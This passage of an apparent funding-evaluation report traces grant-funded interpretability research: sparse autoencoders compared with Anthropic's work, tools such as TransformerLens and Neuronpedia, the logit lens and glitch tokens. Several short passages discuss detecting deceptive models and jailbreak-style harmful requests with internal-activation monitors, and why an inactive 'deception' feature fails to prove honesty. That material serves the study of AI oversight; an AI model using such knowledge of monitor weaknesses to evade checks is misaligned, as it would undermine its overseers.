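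The $220,000 stipend was nearly six times the fund's average grant of about $37,000 between January 2022 and April 2023. Under Habryka's rule of industry pay minus 30%, it corresponds to an industry salary of about $314,000, or $225,000 to $262,000 if the stipend also included his supplement for the self-employed. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund acknowledges that the rate was high and defends it by citing Turner's earning potential and the quality of his earlier work.

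### Google DeepMind and after

Google DeepMind hired Turner as a research scientist in November 2023, so the LTFF can take at most indirect credit for his research after that. He continued to mentor MATS fellows.

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) explains that Google had signed a contract with the US military that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had sent the company's chief executive a 25-page proposal for contract terms and independent checks, but the senior policy staff who were supposed to evaluate it never replied. He did not join another AI company and described himself as unemployed. The article's biographical note calls him an independent alignment researcher again, two months before the LTFF closed.

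## Sparse autoencoders: independents and Anthropic publish the same idea

Researchers usually build a steering vector from a pair of prompts, so they have to decide in advance what to look for inside a model. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a model's activations into thousands of candidate concepts, and people work out afterwards what each one means. In September 2023, five researchers, several of them on grants, published a paper applying the method to language models. Anthropic's interpretability team published its own paper on the method on 4 October. The two papers allow an unusually direct comparison between grant-funded work and a laboratory's.

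### Why single neurons are hard to read

Explaining a neural network by finding out what each neuron responds to often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed an explanation called superposition. A network benefits from representing more features (distinct properties of its input) than it has neurons. It therefore represents each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and adds the patterns of the features that are present. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives a hypothetical example in which a model writes "prince" because its activations equal 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 ×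 young. The patterns overlap and can interfere, but only slightly if few features are active at a time.

If this is right, the meaningful units are the directions, and researchers have to recover them from the activations without knowing what the features are or how many exist.

### How the method works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one with a single hidden layer, usually wider than the input. Given a list of activations x, it computes

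c = ReLU(Mx + b)  and  x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one feature, and each number in c is the strength of that feature in this input. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in c)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions that use few features, and α sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the numbers in c, without using fewer features.

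Suppose a model has just two activations, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.1, some possible descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 × C | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
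| 1.95 × C | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

A and B together rebuild the activations perfectly, but C does so alone and with a lower penalty. A slightly weakened C gives the lowest loss, so the penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some later designs correct this by choosing the features in one step and measuring their strength in another. In real training, the autoencoder also has to learn the directions from millions of examples.

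### From artificial data to language models

The grantees used an existing method. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried it at the AI company Conjecture and published an interim report in 2022, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and were slightly surprised that the autoencoder recovered the features. The results on a small language model looked so different that they could not tell whether the method had worked. In early 2023, their *Minor sparse coding update* reported more encouraging results from an even smaller model.

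In a comment on the interim report, Tristan Hume of Anthropic wrote that the company had recently been working on very similar things. Anthropic's experiments at that point used synthetic data and small networks.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith rebuilt the experiment and released their own version, which they announced in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Robert Huben also replicated part of the work. Smith then found features that looked meaningful in a six-layer language model, and Cunningham scored them automatically. The group published these steps as interim reports before writing the paper with Sharkey and Aidan Ewart.

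### What the independent team found

The team studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million lists of activations, mostly from the residual stream. Each run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so computing costs were not a serious obstacle for people on small stipends.

To measure interpretability, they showed GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity. The first five features in one layer show how uneven the results were:

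| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

On average, the features scored well above single neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. Their advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 one of the statistical methods did about as well, and in the last layer the features scored hardly better than the alternatives.

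A high score shows that a feature has a describable pattern, but the model might not use that feature. The team therefore ran a causal test on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the features, and copied some of them into the run on the original sentence to make the model's predictions match those for the Vanessa version. This took fewer and smaller changes with sparse features than with components from principal component analysis, a statistical method. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

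The features fell far short of fully describing the model. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with versions rebuilt from the features, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked poorly on the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention layers), where many features never became active.

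### Who paid the five authors

| Author | Affiliation in the paper | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS | MATS; $35,923 from the LTFF (October 2023) |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI and Bristol AI Safety Centre | $7,929 (October 2023) and $23,159 (March 2024) from the LTFF |
| Logan Riggs Smith | EleutherAI | $40,000 from the LTFF every six months for two years |
| Robert Huben | None | Open Philanthropy grant |
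| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | No personal grant acknowledged |

EleutherAI is a nonprofit that builds and studies open language models, and Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI the computing power, and OpenAI donated the credits for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Logan Smith and Huben best fit the definition of a grant-funded independent researcher. Cunningham worked on the project within MATS, and Sharkey had an employer.

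The dates and purposes of the LTFF's grants complicate its claim to credit for the result. Zhang and colleagues list the awards to Cunningham and Ewart as made in October 2023, after the preprint appeared. These awards cannot have paid for the findings unless the fund had promised the money earlier. It may have done so for Cunningham, since one purpose of that grant was to draft a paper on the project by the end of MATS.

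Logan Smith's stipend, worth $160,000 over the two years, covered the period of the research. But the six-month grant that the LTFF singled out for praise was officially for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. Only the October 2023 grant was explicitly for work on sparse autoencoders. As with Turner, the LTFF had funded a person who then found a better project.

### Anthropic's version

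| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two existing multi-layer models | A one-layer model built for research |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP layer, with 512 neurons |
| Training examples | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Number of features | 0.5 to 8 times the input's dimensions | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |
| Interpretability ratings | Automated | Human and automated |
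| Causal evidence | Swapping names in a known task; removing features | Removing features; forcing them to stay on |

Anthropic's paper had about two dozen authors and used at least 160 times as much training data as the independents did. Its researchers found that more data made the features sharper. They had also tried building models without superposition, but dropped the idea when neurons in those models still responded to unrelated things.

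Their human ratings covered 162 features and neurons. The rater, one of the authors, did not know which were which. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not form a guess about a typical neuron.

Bricken and colleagues also examined individual features. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% when the feature was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to its maximum changed what the model wrote. The researchers then trained a second model from a different random start and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. As a control, they also shuffled the first model's weights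 and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. They could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from those for single words.

Anthropic's paper credits the independents generously, calling their work a "parallel investigation" and thanking four of the five authors for detailed comments. It credits Sharkey and his Conjecture colleagues with focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options. It cites the independents' results on larger models as a reason to believe its own findings would extend beyond a one-layer model.

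### Which paper gave others a reason to continue

Zhang praised both bodies of work in the LTFF's payout report. A senior researcher objected that the independents' evidence did not settle whether the method worked, while Anthropic's was strong enough for others to build on. The researcher did not dispute the timing.

The comparison mostly supports this. Anthropic had human ratings, a second model and a control with shuffled weights, while the independents relied mainly on an automated score. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that common quality measures are broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. A good average automated score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Anthropic also used automated scores, but relied on them less.

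Soon after Anthropic's paper, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, released code, two trained autoencoders and a tutorial with his *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He found that the core results held up on another one-layer model.

But the objection undervalues what the independents added. Their tests on Pythia made it harder to dismiss Anthropic's features as a peculiarity of a one-layer model, and their name-swapping experiment does not depend on the automated scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2024, listing it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* treats the two papers as a form of replication, which is fair because the teams used different models and studied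 different parts of them.

### Expansion, then disappointment

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling to customers (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). Anthropic used one of them, a Golden Gate Bridge feature, to make Golden Gate Claude. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a member of the independent team noted that the sparse autoencoder design was almost identical to what both teams had used eight months before. They also estimated that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations, the strongest ones, had much to do with the bridge.

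Other organisations invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling them up one of its two main goals. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, also built on the method, and its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites both the Conjecture report and the independents' paper. Tools such as SAELens made it easier for outsiders to train autoencoders. The LTFF raised its bar for interpretability grants because other funders and employers had entered the field.

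In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team reported that its work on sparse autoencoders had been less useful than it had hoped. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests that used tricks absent from the training examples. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. They had expected a classifier using sparse features to handle unfamiliar tricks better, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

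| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar examples, clearly worse on unfamiliar tricks |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Clearly worse on unfamiliar tricks |

The last result suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the detector needed. Training it further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on the method and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested many more classification tasks and found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. They did this work in a MATS group led by Nanda, as they explain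 in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that linear probes have an unfair advantage, because someone has to label examples of harmful requests before training a probe, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. In one case, the features showed the Google DeepMind team that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have exploited, and the team corrected the data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

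Lamsiyah and colleagues review 138 studies and find that researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely, with results that depend on the task. In one application, engineers remove the features that encode a text's language so that a search engine can match documents by meaning across languages. For steering, the approach that Turner's team pioneered can work better than autoencoder features. In a test that steered Llama 3.1 to answer in a chosen language, vectors computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while vectors built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

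The results fall furthest short of the original safety goal. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues hoped to move towards a complete list of a model's features, which would let developers guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. Lewis Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true list exists. Another problem is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover because a specialised feature has taken them over. A developer who sees no activity in a "deception" feature therefore cannot conclude that the model is being honest.

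### Dividing the credit

Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the LTFF-funded researchers who had worked on sparse autoencoders. When a laboratory hires a grantee, the funder can be tempted to claim credit for the original paper, the laboratory's similar paper and everything the researcher does in the new job. To keep such claims in proportion, it helps to ask who had the result first, how soon the laboratory would have had it anyway, and whether the grant paid for a finding or for a researcher's training.

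The independents were ahead of Anthropic only in publishing a detailed test of sparse autoencoders on ordinary multi-layer language models. Anthropic had supplied the theory of superposition, and Conjecture's employees had shown that a sparse autoencoder could undo superposition in artificial data. Sharkey, one of the independents, brought the idea from Conjecture. Academics had applied related techniques to language models as early as 2021.

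Anthropic would have had the result almost as soon without the independents. Hume's comment shows the company was working on the problem before they began their replication, and it published its paper less than five weeks after theirs. If a finding stays useful for five years and is equally valuable each week, a five-week lead accounts for about 2% of its value. One commenter on Huben's post saw this as a case of multiple discovery, in which several teams race for the same easy gains and none is essential.

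This calculation leaves out work that Anthropic would not have produced. The independents released working code when Conjecture's was closed, and they tested larger models than Anthropic did. The grants deserve more credit for these contributions than for the discovery. The calculation could also undervalue the grants if the independents' interim reports encouraged Anthropic to concentrate on sparse autoencoders. However, Anthropic credits this to Conjecture's report, which no LTFF grant paid for.

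Cunningham is the clearest example of a trained researcher. By May 2024, seven months after the LTFF award, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham later worked at the company on judging whether features are interpretable (Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*) and on training autoencoders more efficiently (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*).

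Even so, the LTFF cannot take credit for all of this. Anthropic would have hired somebody else if Cunningham had been unavailable, so the gain is the difference between Cunningham and the next candidate, plus any time saved in training. MATS has at least as good a claim to that gain, because it supported Cunningham during the research. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper also lists Callum McDougall and Monte MacDiarmid, who had both received LTFF money for other interpretability projects. The presence of three former grantees on one paper suggests that the fund was good at spotting people a leading laboratory would want.

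Without Logan Smith's stipend, CoreWeave's computers or Conjecture's idea, the 2023 paper might not have existed, or might have come out after Anthropic's. If each of these backers compares the whole paper with only its own spending, all of them will seem to have found a bargain. A fair estimate compares the paper with everything that went into it, including MATS, the donated computing and Sharkey's time. On that basis the paper was still cheap, but a funder in 2023 could have had most of the same knowledge by waiting a month for Anthropic's.

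## Research software: TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia

The independents who tested sparse autoencoders had to rebuild Conjecture's experiment because its code was proprietary. Neel Nanda had run into a similar problem the year before. He had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which used an internal tool called Garcon to inspect its models. After leaving to try independent research, he found plenty of free software for running and training language models but very little for examining their internals, so he wrote TransformerLens in 2022. Garcon heavily inspired the core features of TransformerLens, according to the documentation, which credits no funder for the original work.

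Two other tools developed around TransformerLens. SAELens is a library for training and using sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up what activates a model's features.

| Tool | Original author | Early support | Who runs it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, 2022 | No funder credited | Jonah Larson and Bryce Meyer |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, 2024 | Grants and a MATS place for Bloom's research | David Chanin, with Decode Research |
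| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin, 2023 | Lin's own time and money, then small grants | Lin, at Decode Research |

### Reading and replacing activations

A language model normally takes in text, returns a score for each possible next token and discards its intermediate activations. TransformerLens adds a named "hook point" at each important step of the calculation. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the older name for the residual stream as it enters the first layer. A user can save the activations at any hook point, or supply a short function that changes them before the rest of the model runs.

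Programmers could already do this with general machine learning software, but each model's code had its own names for the model's parts. TransformerLens used the same names for the parts of every supported model, so a script written for one would usually work on another.

Activation patching, a standard experiment in the field, involves saving and replacing activations. It needs two sentences that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A model that has learned these capitals will continue the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". The researcher measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". This difference might be +4 for the sentence about France and −4 for the one about Italy.

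1. Run the model on the French sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Italian sentence, but at one layer and one word, replace the residual stream with the saved French version.
3. See how far the result moves from −4 towards +4.
4. Repeat for every layer and every word.

GPT-2 Small, a popular model for such work, has 12 layers, so a sentence of five tokens takes only 60 short runs. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

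| Word and layer replaced | "Paris" minus "Rome" | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Country, early layer | +3.6 | 95% |
| Country, late layer | −3.6 | 5% |
| "is", early layer | −4.0 | 0% |
| "is", late layer | +3.2 | 90% |

The gap between the two sentences is 8, so a move from −4 to +3.6 recovers 7.6/8, or 95%. In this example, the early layers hold the information about the country at the country's position. By the late layers, the model has copied it to the last word, where it makes its prediction. The researcher could next patch individual attention heads, which move information between words, to find the ones that did the copying.

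Patching "The", "capital" or "of" would change nothing, because the model processes text from left to right and the sentences are identical up to the country. The experiment therefore can't show how the model detects that the sentence is about a capital. To study that, the researcher would need a pair such as "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is". Any single pair may be unusual, so researchers normally average over many.

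### Bloom's path from decision transformers to SAELens

Bloom spent more than two years at a software company that processed biomedical data before moving into AI safety. In February 2023 the LTFF granted him $50,000 to find circuits in decision transformers, and he used TransformerLens for the work. According to Bergal and colleagues, Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, was especially excited about "preference directions" that Bloom had constructed in the network's embedding space (the numbers it converts its inputs into). Larsen saw these as a first step towards redirecting a system's search, which is also the aim of Wentworth's plan, but he thought researchers would need to understand the search circuits much better.

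Bloom wrote a library for studying decision transformers, but his later tools reached many more people. He took over maintaining TransformerLens from Nanda, who also mentored him at MATS. In early 2024 he released sparse autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small, with about 25,000 features per layer and 295,000 in total, so other researchers could study the model's features without first training an autoencoder.

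SAELens lets researchers train an autoencoder on a model's activations, or load one that somebody else has trained, and insert it into the running model. They can then switch off a single feature and see how the output changes, much as they can with raw activations in TransformerLens. The code for inserting autoencoders was briefly part of TransformerLens, until its maintainers moved it to SAELens in 2024.

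Bloom also co-founded Decode Research, the small organisation behind Neuronpedia, and supervised newcomers to the field. In late 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom requested between $6,400 and $18,800 in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a proposal to study whether some autoencoder features make sense only in groups. They put the money raised through Decode and Neuronpedia at more than $500,000, over ten times Bloom's first grant. Bloom compared sparse autoencoders to a microscope with a scratched lens, whose scratches researchers could not yet distinguish from what they were looking at.

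He later joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, to work on methods for examining a model's internals.

The LTFF deserves only part of the credit for this. Its grant covered six months, and SAELens came out about a year after the award. By then Bloom had received other funding and a place at MATS. The grant most plausibly gave Bloom, a data scientist, time to become a full-time interpretability researcher. His main alternative was an engineering job at a safety organisation. He might have made the same change there, but an employer would have been less likely to let him spend months on software for people outside the organisation.

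### Neuronpedia's change from a game to a reference work

Lin is a former Apple engineer whose most popular app had over a million downloads. He built the first version of Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, before seeking funding. It was a game in which players tried to improve on GPT-4's explanations of what neurons in a small model respond to. A program scored the explanations in much the same way that the independent researchers scored explanations of their features.

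Austin Chen of the crowdfunding site Manifund paid Lin $2,500 for work already done, which Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Chen was impressed by the website but wasn't sure whether it would help with AI safety. Another commenter enjoyed the game but could not see its use, and asked why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself. Lin replied that the automatic explanations weren't good enough. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of EA Funds, approved another $25,000.

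*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Players were therefore about as good as GPT-4 on this measure, but far slower. By March 2025 the site held over 50 million explanations, a number only automation could produce, so the sceptical commenter was largely right about the game.

Lin dropped it in early 2024 on Bloom's advice, and the two uploaded Bloom's GPT-2 features. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely and how often it is active. Visitors can also test the feature on their own text, which is useful because the strongest examples can mislead, as they did with Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature. On another page, visitors can strengthen a feature and read what the model then writes.

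The grants had run out by 9 February 2024. Lin was paying for the site himself and working more than 70 hours a week, doing all the programming, design and user support. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* sets out his request for $250,000 to run the site for a year:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Taxes | About $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
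| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |
| Living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |

The LTFF then funded the site for a year. Without that money, Lin would have had to keep living on his savings or find paid work, just as researchers were starting to need the site. The fund has a stronger claim to some credit for Neuronpedia than for SAELens, because its grant paid directly for the product that people went on to use. Chen later called the original $2,500 grant one of the most prescient Chen had made.

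### Who uses the tools

In mid-2025 a supporter of TransformerLens counted over 500 public code repositories that depended on it, according to Manifund. Some are probably coursework or abandoned experiments, but they also include projects by Meta's research division, Apollo Research, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, all of which employ engineers who could have written their own tools.

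Callum McDougall wrote the interpretability part of the ARENA course in TransformerLens and says the library was invaluable in creating the course. Bloom took ARENA before he became the library's maintainer. Published work that used TransformerLens includes Nanda's study of how a small network learns arithmetic, a method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues for finding circuits automatically, and the 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda that is evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis.

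The best evidence of Neuronpedia's value is that leading AI companies use it to present their own research. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, Decode planned 40 million feature pages for it. In 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and Decode built the version that runs on Neuronpedia, where people can use it without writing code. By 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data, including material from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University and Stanford, all of which could have built their own websites.

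Neuronpedia has also remained active since researchers became disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It hosts AxBench, a Stanford benchmark on which even simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Its featured releases in 2026 include newer approaches from Anthropic, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. Lin and Bloom had said from the start that they expected some of what they built to become obsolete. Because the site can display many kinds of results, it lost less than a tool built for one method would have.

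### Why one person could build them

Nanda already knew from Garcon what a good tool should do. He also didn't need a company's computers, because many open questions in interpretability concerned small models that run in a free online notebook. Lin's first version of Neuronpedia reused data and code from OpenAI and examples that Nanda had collected for an earlier website. Both men did a great deal of skilled work, but AI companies had paid for much of the knowledge they started from.

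The companies had less reason to release general tools. Anthropic needed Garcon to work with its own models and computers, whereas outsiders needed a tool that worked with any public model. Answering outside users' questions and adding the models they request takes engineers' time and does little for a company's own research. Companies did release things that needed less support, such as OpenAI's data and scoring code and Google DeepMind's trained autoencoders. Anthropic also released tracing software, which two participants in its fellowship programme wrote with staff as mentors.

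University researchers later built similar tools. A group at Northeastern University made NNsight, which can inspect and change activations in a wide range of models and run large models remotely on shared computers. Stanford researchers made pyvene, another library for changing activations. Both appeared within about two years of TransformerLens, so without Nanda the field would probably have had a similar library by 2024. His head start was still valuable because ARENA began and many independent researchers entered the field during those years. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with the group that made NNsight.

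Very large models remain harder for outsiders to study. In February 2026, engineers at Goodfire described the company's system for collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. TransformerLens 3.0 came out two months later, but its new way of loading models did not yet support splitting a model across several processors, which a model of that size requires.

### Paying for maintenance

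The design that made TransformerLens convenient also made it hard to keep up to date. Its developers had to rewrite each new type of model inside the library, and any small difference from the original could introduce errors. As companies released more models, the library fell behind. By March 2024 many users had been waiting a long time for a reply to their code contributions, and Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he started part-time in April and that the project accepted about 30 contributions from around 20 people in the first month.

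Meyer then designed a replacement that leaves each model's original code in place and adds the hook points around it. Developers now need to write only a short adapter for each type of model. Version 2 supported about 200 models. Larson (2026) announced the new version on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0*, and it supports 9,000.

This work cost little for the number of people who relied on it. In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for a junior contributor, and said that $30,000 would cover the rest of the year. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $13,000 from Nanda that July and about $5,000 from two others. All three were regrantors, people who give out money from a Manifund budget at their own discretion. In August Nanda gave $7,000 for David Chanin to work on SAELens, after Curt Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, decided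 to leave. Chanin had helped identify absorption, the flaw that makes an inactive feature hard to interpret.

The two libraries received about $25,000, just over 1% of the $2 million that Manifund's regrantors gave away between spring 2025 and summer 2026. Meyer later found enough money to work full-time until the end of 2025. He stepped back soon afterwards, and Jonah Larson, a former colleague, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new types of model, which could reduce the paid work the library needs.

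Much of this support depended on Nanda. He wrote TransformerLens, mentored the person who took it over, and encouraged Meyer and Chanin to apply for the money he gave them. He declared a conflict of interest in Meyer's case because several of his own projects would benefit, though he had no financial stake. He probably understood the need better than any other funder, and the sums were small. A greater risk than the conflict of interest was that two widely used libraries might have had no paid maintainer if he had been busy or lost interest.

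Companies that benefit from the tools could pay for more of this work. Decode sought charitable money for the computing behind its Gemma Scope pages, although Google had made the autoencoders and could easily have afforded it. According to Manifund, Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. The grant benefited outside researchers as well as Google, but it used money that could have supported work no company wanted to pay for. Neuronpedia now has the broadest support of the three tools, and its listed backers include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the since-closed LTFF.

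## Forum posts that the machine learning literature took up

TransformerLens and Neuronpedia spread because they saved other researchers work, and a few forum posts have spread for much the same reason. The posts reached conference papers, university courses and companies that build language models, although nobody had formally reviewed them.

### The logit lens

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token only after its last layer. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist showed how to read a provisional prediction from every earlier layer.

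The largest version of GPT-2 has a matrix W with a row of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens it knows. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's row by the final activations, number by number, and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for such a score) applies the same step too early:

scores at layer ℓ = W × (activations after layer ℓ)

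Suppose a model has only two activations and three tokens, with the rows "Paris" = (1, 0), "London" = (0.6, 0.8) and "the" = (0, 1). With invented activations, the lens might show this for "The capital of France is":

| Layer | Activations | "Paris" | "London" | "the" | Top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | the |
| Middle | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | London |
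| Last | (4, 1) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Paris |

GPT-2 behaved somewhat like this. Its early layers produced nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right grammatical type, and later layers refined them. Given only "an aut" from the phrase "an autoregressive language model", its early layers predicted "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". The prediction was often nearly final long before the last layer.

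A network could rearrange its activations at every layer and still compute the same output, in which case the logit lens would show gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 avoids this because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) builds on the logit lens and reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer before reading out the prediction. nostalgebraist had noticed the need for something similar by May 2021, when a notebook added to the post tried the logit lens on more models and included a modified version that helped greatly with some of them.

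More than 60 later forum posts and comments link to the original post, at least eight of them from 2026, including work on auditing models for hidden behaviour. The Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches the method in a course and describes it as the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model.

nostalgebraist acknowledged no funder in the post, and nothing in it suggests a grant. It is best treated as unpaid work, although the circumstances of a pseudonymous author are hard to check. As a comparison case, it shows that someone with a public model, a free notebook and a good idea could produce a standard method without any of the money described so far.

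### Glitch tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made their discovery by accident during two months at MATS, while developing a way to find the input that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. As part of this work, they sorted GPT's tokens into clusters of related meaning and looked for the token nearest the centre of each. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were unusually close to the centre of the whole vocabulary.

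Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (February 2023) how OpenAI's models responded when asked to repeat certain strings. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model answered other strings with evasions, insults or remarks such as "You are a banana."

They then tested all 50,257 tokens on that GPT-3 model, which repeated all but a few thousand correctly. ChatGPT repeated most of the rest correctly, leaving 374. About 241 of these led only to ordinary mistakes, usually because they were fragments of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty". The researchers called the other 133 or so "truly weird".

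Their partial explanation was that OpenAI had built the list of tokens from one collection of web text and trained the models on another, more carefully selected one. A username or a piece of a shop's website could be common enough in the first collection to get its own token, yet hardly appear in the second. The model would then never learn how to handle that token.

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere turned the discovery into an automatic test. The test relies on a side effect of training. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. A token that never appears in the text is never the right answer, so training keeps pushing its row of the output matrix the same way, and the rows of all such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of some tokens they knew to be unused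 and looked for other rows that pointed the same way. For models that store input and output rows separately, they looked for unusually short input rows.

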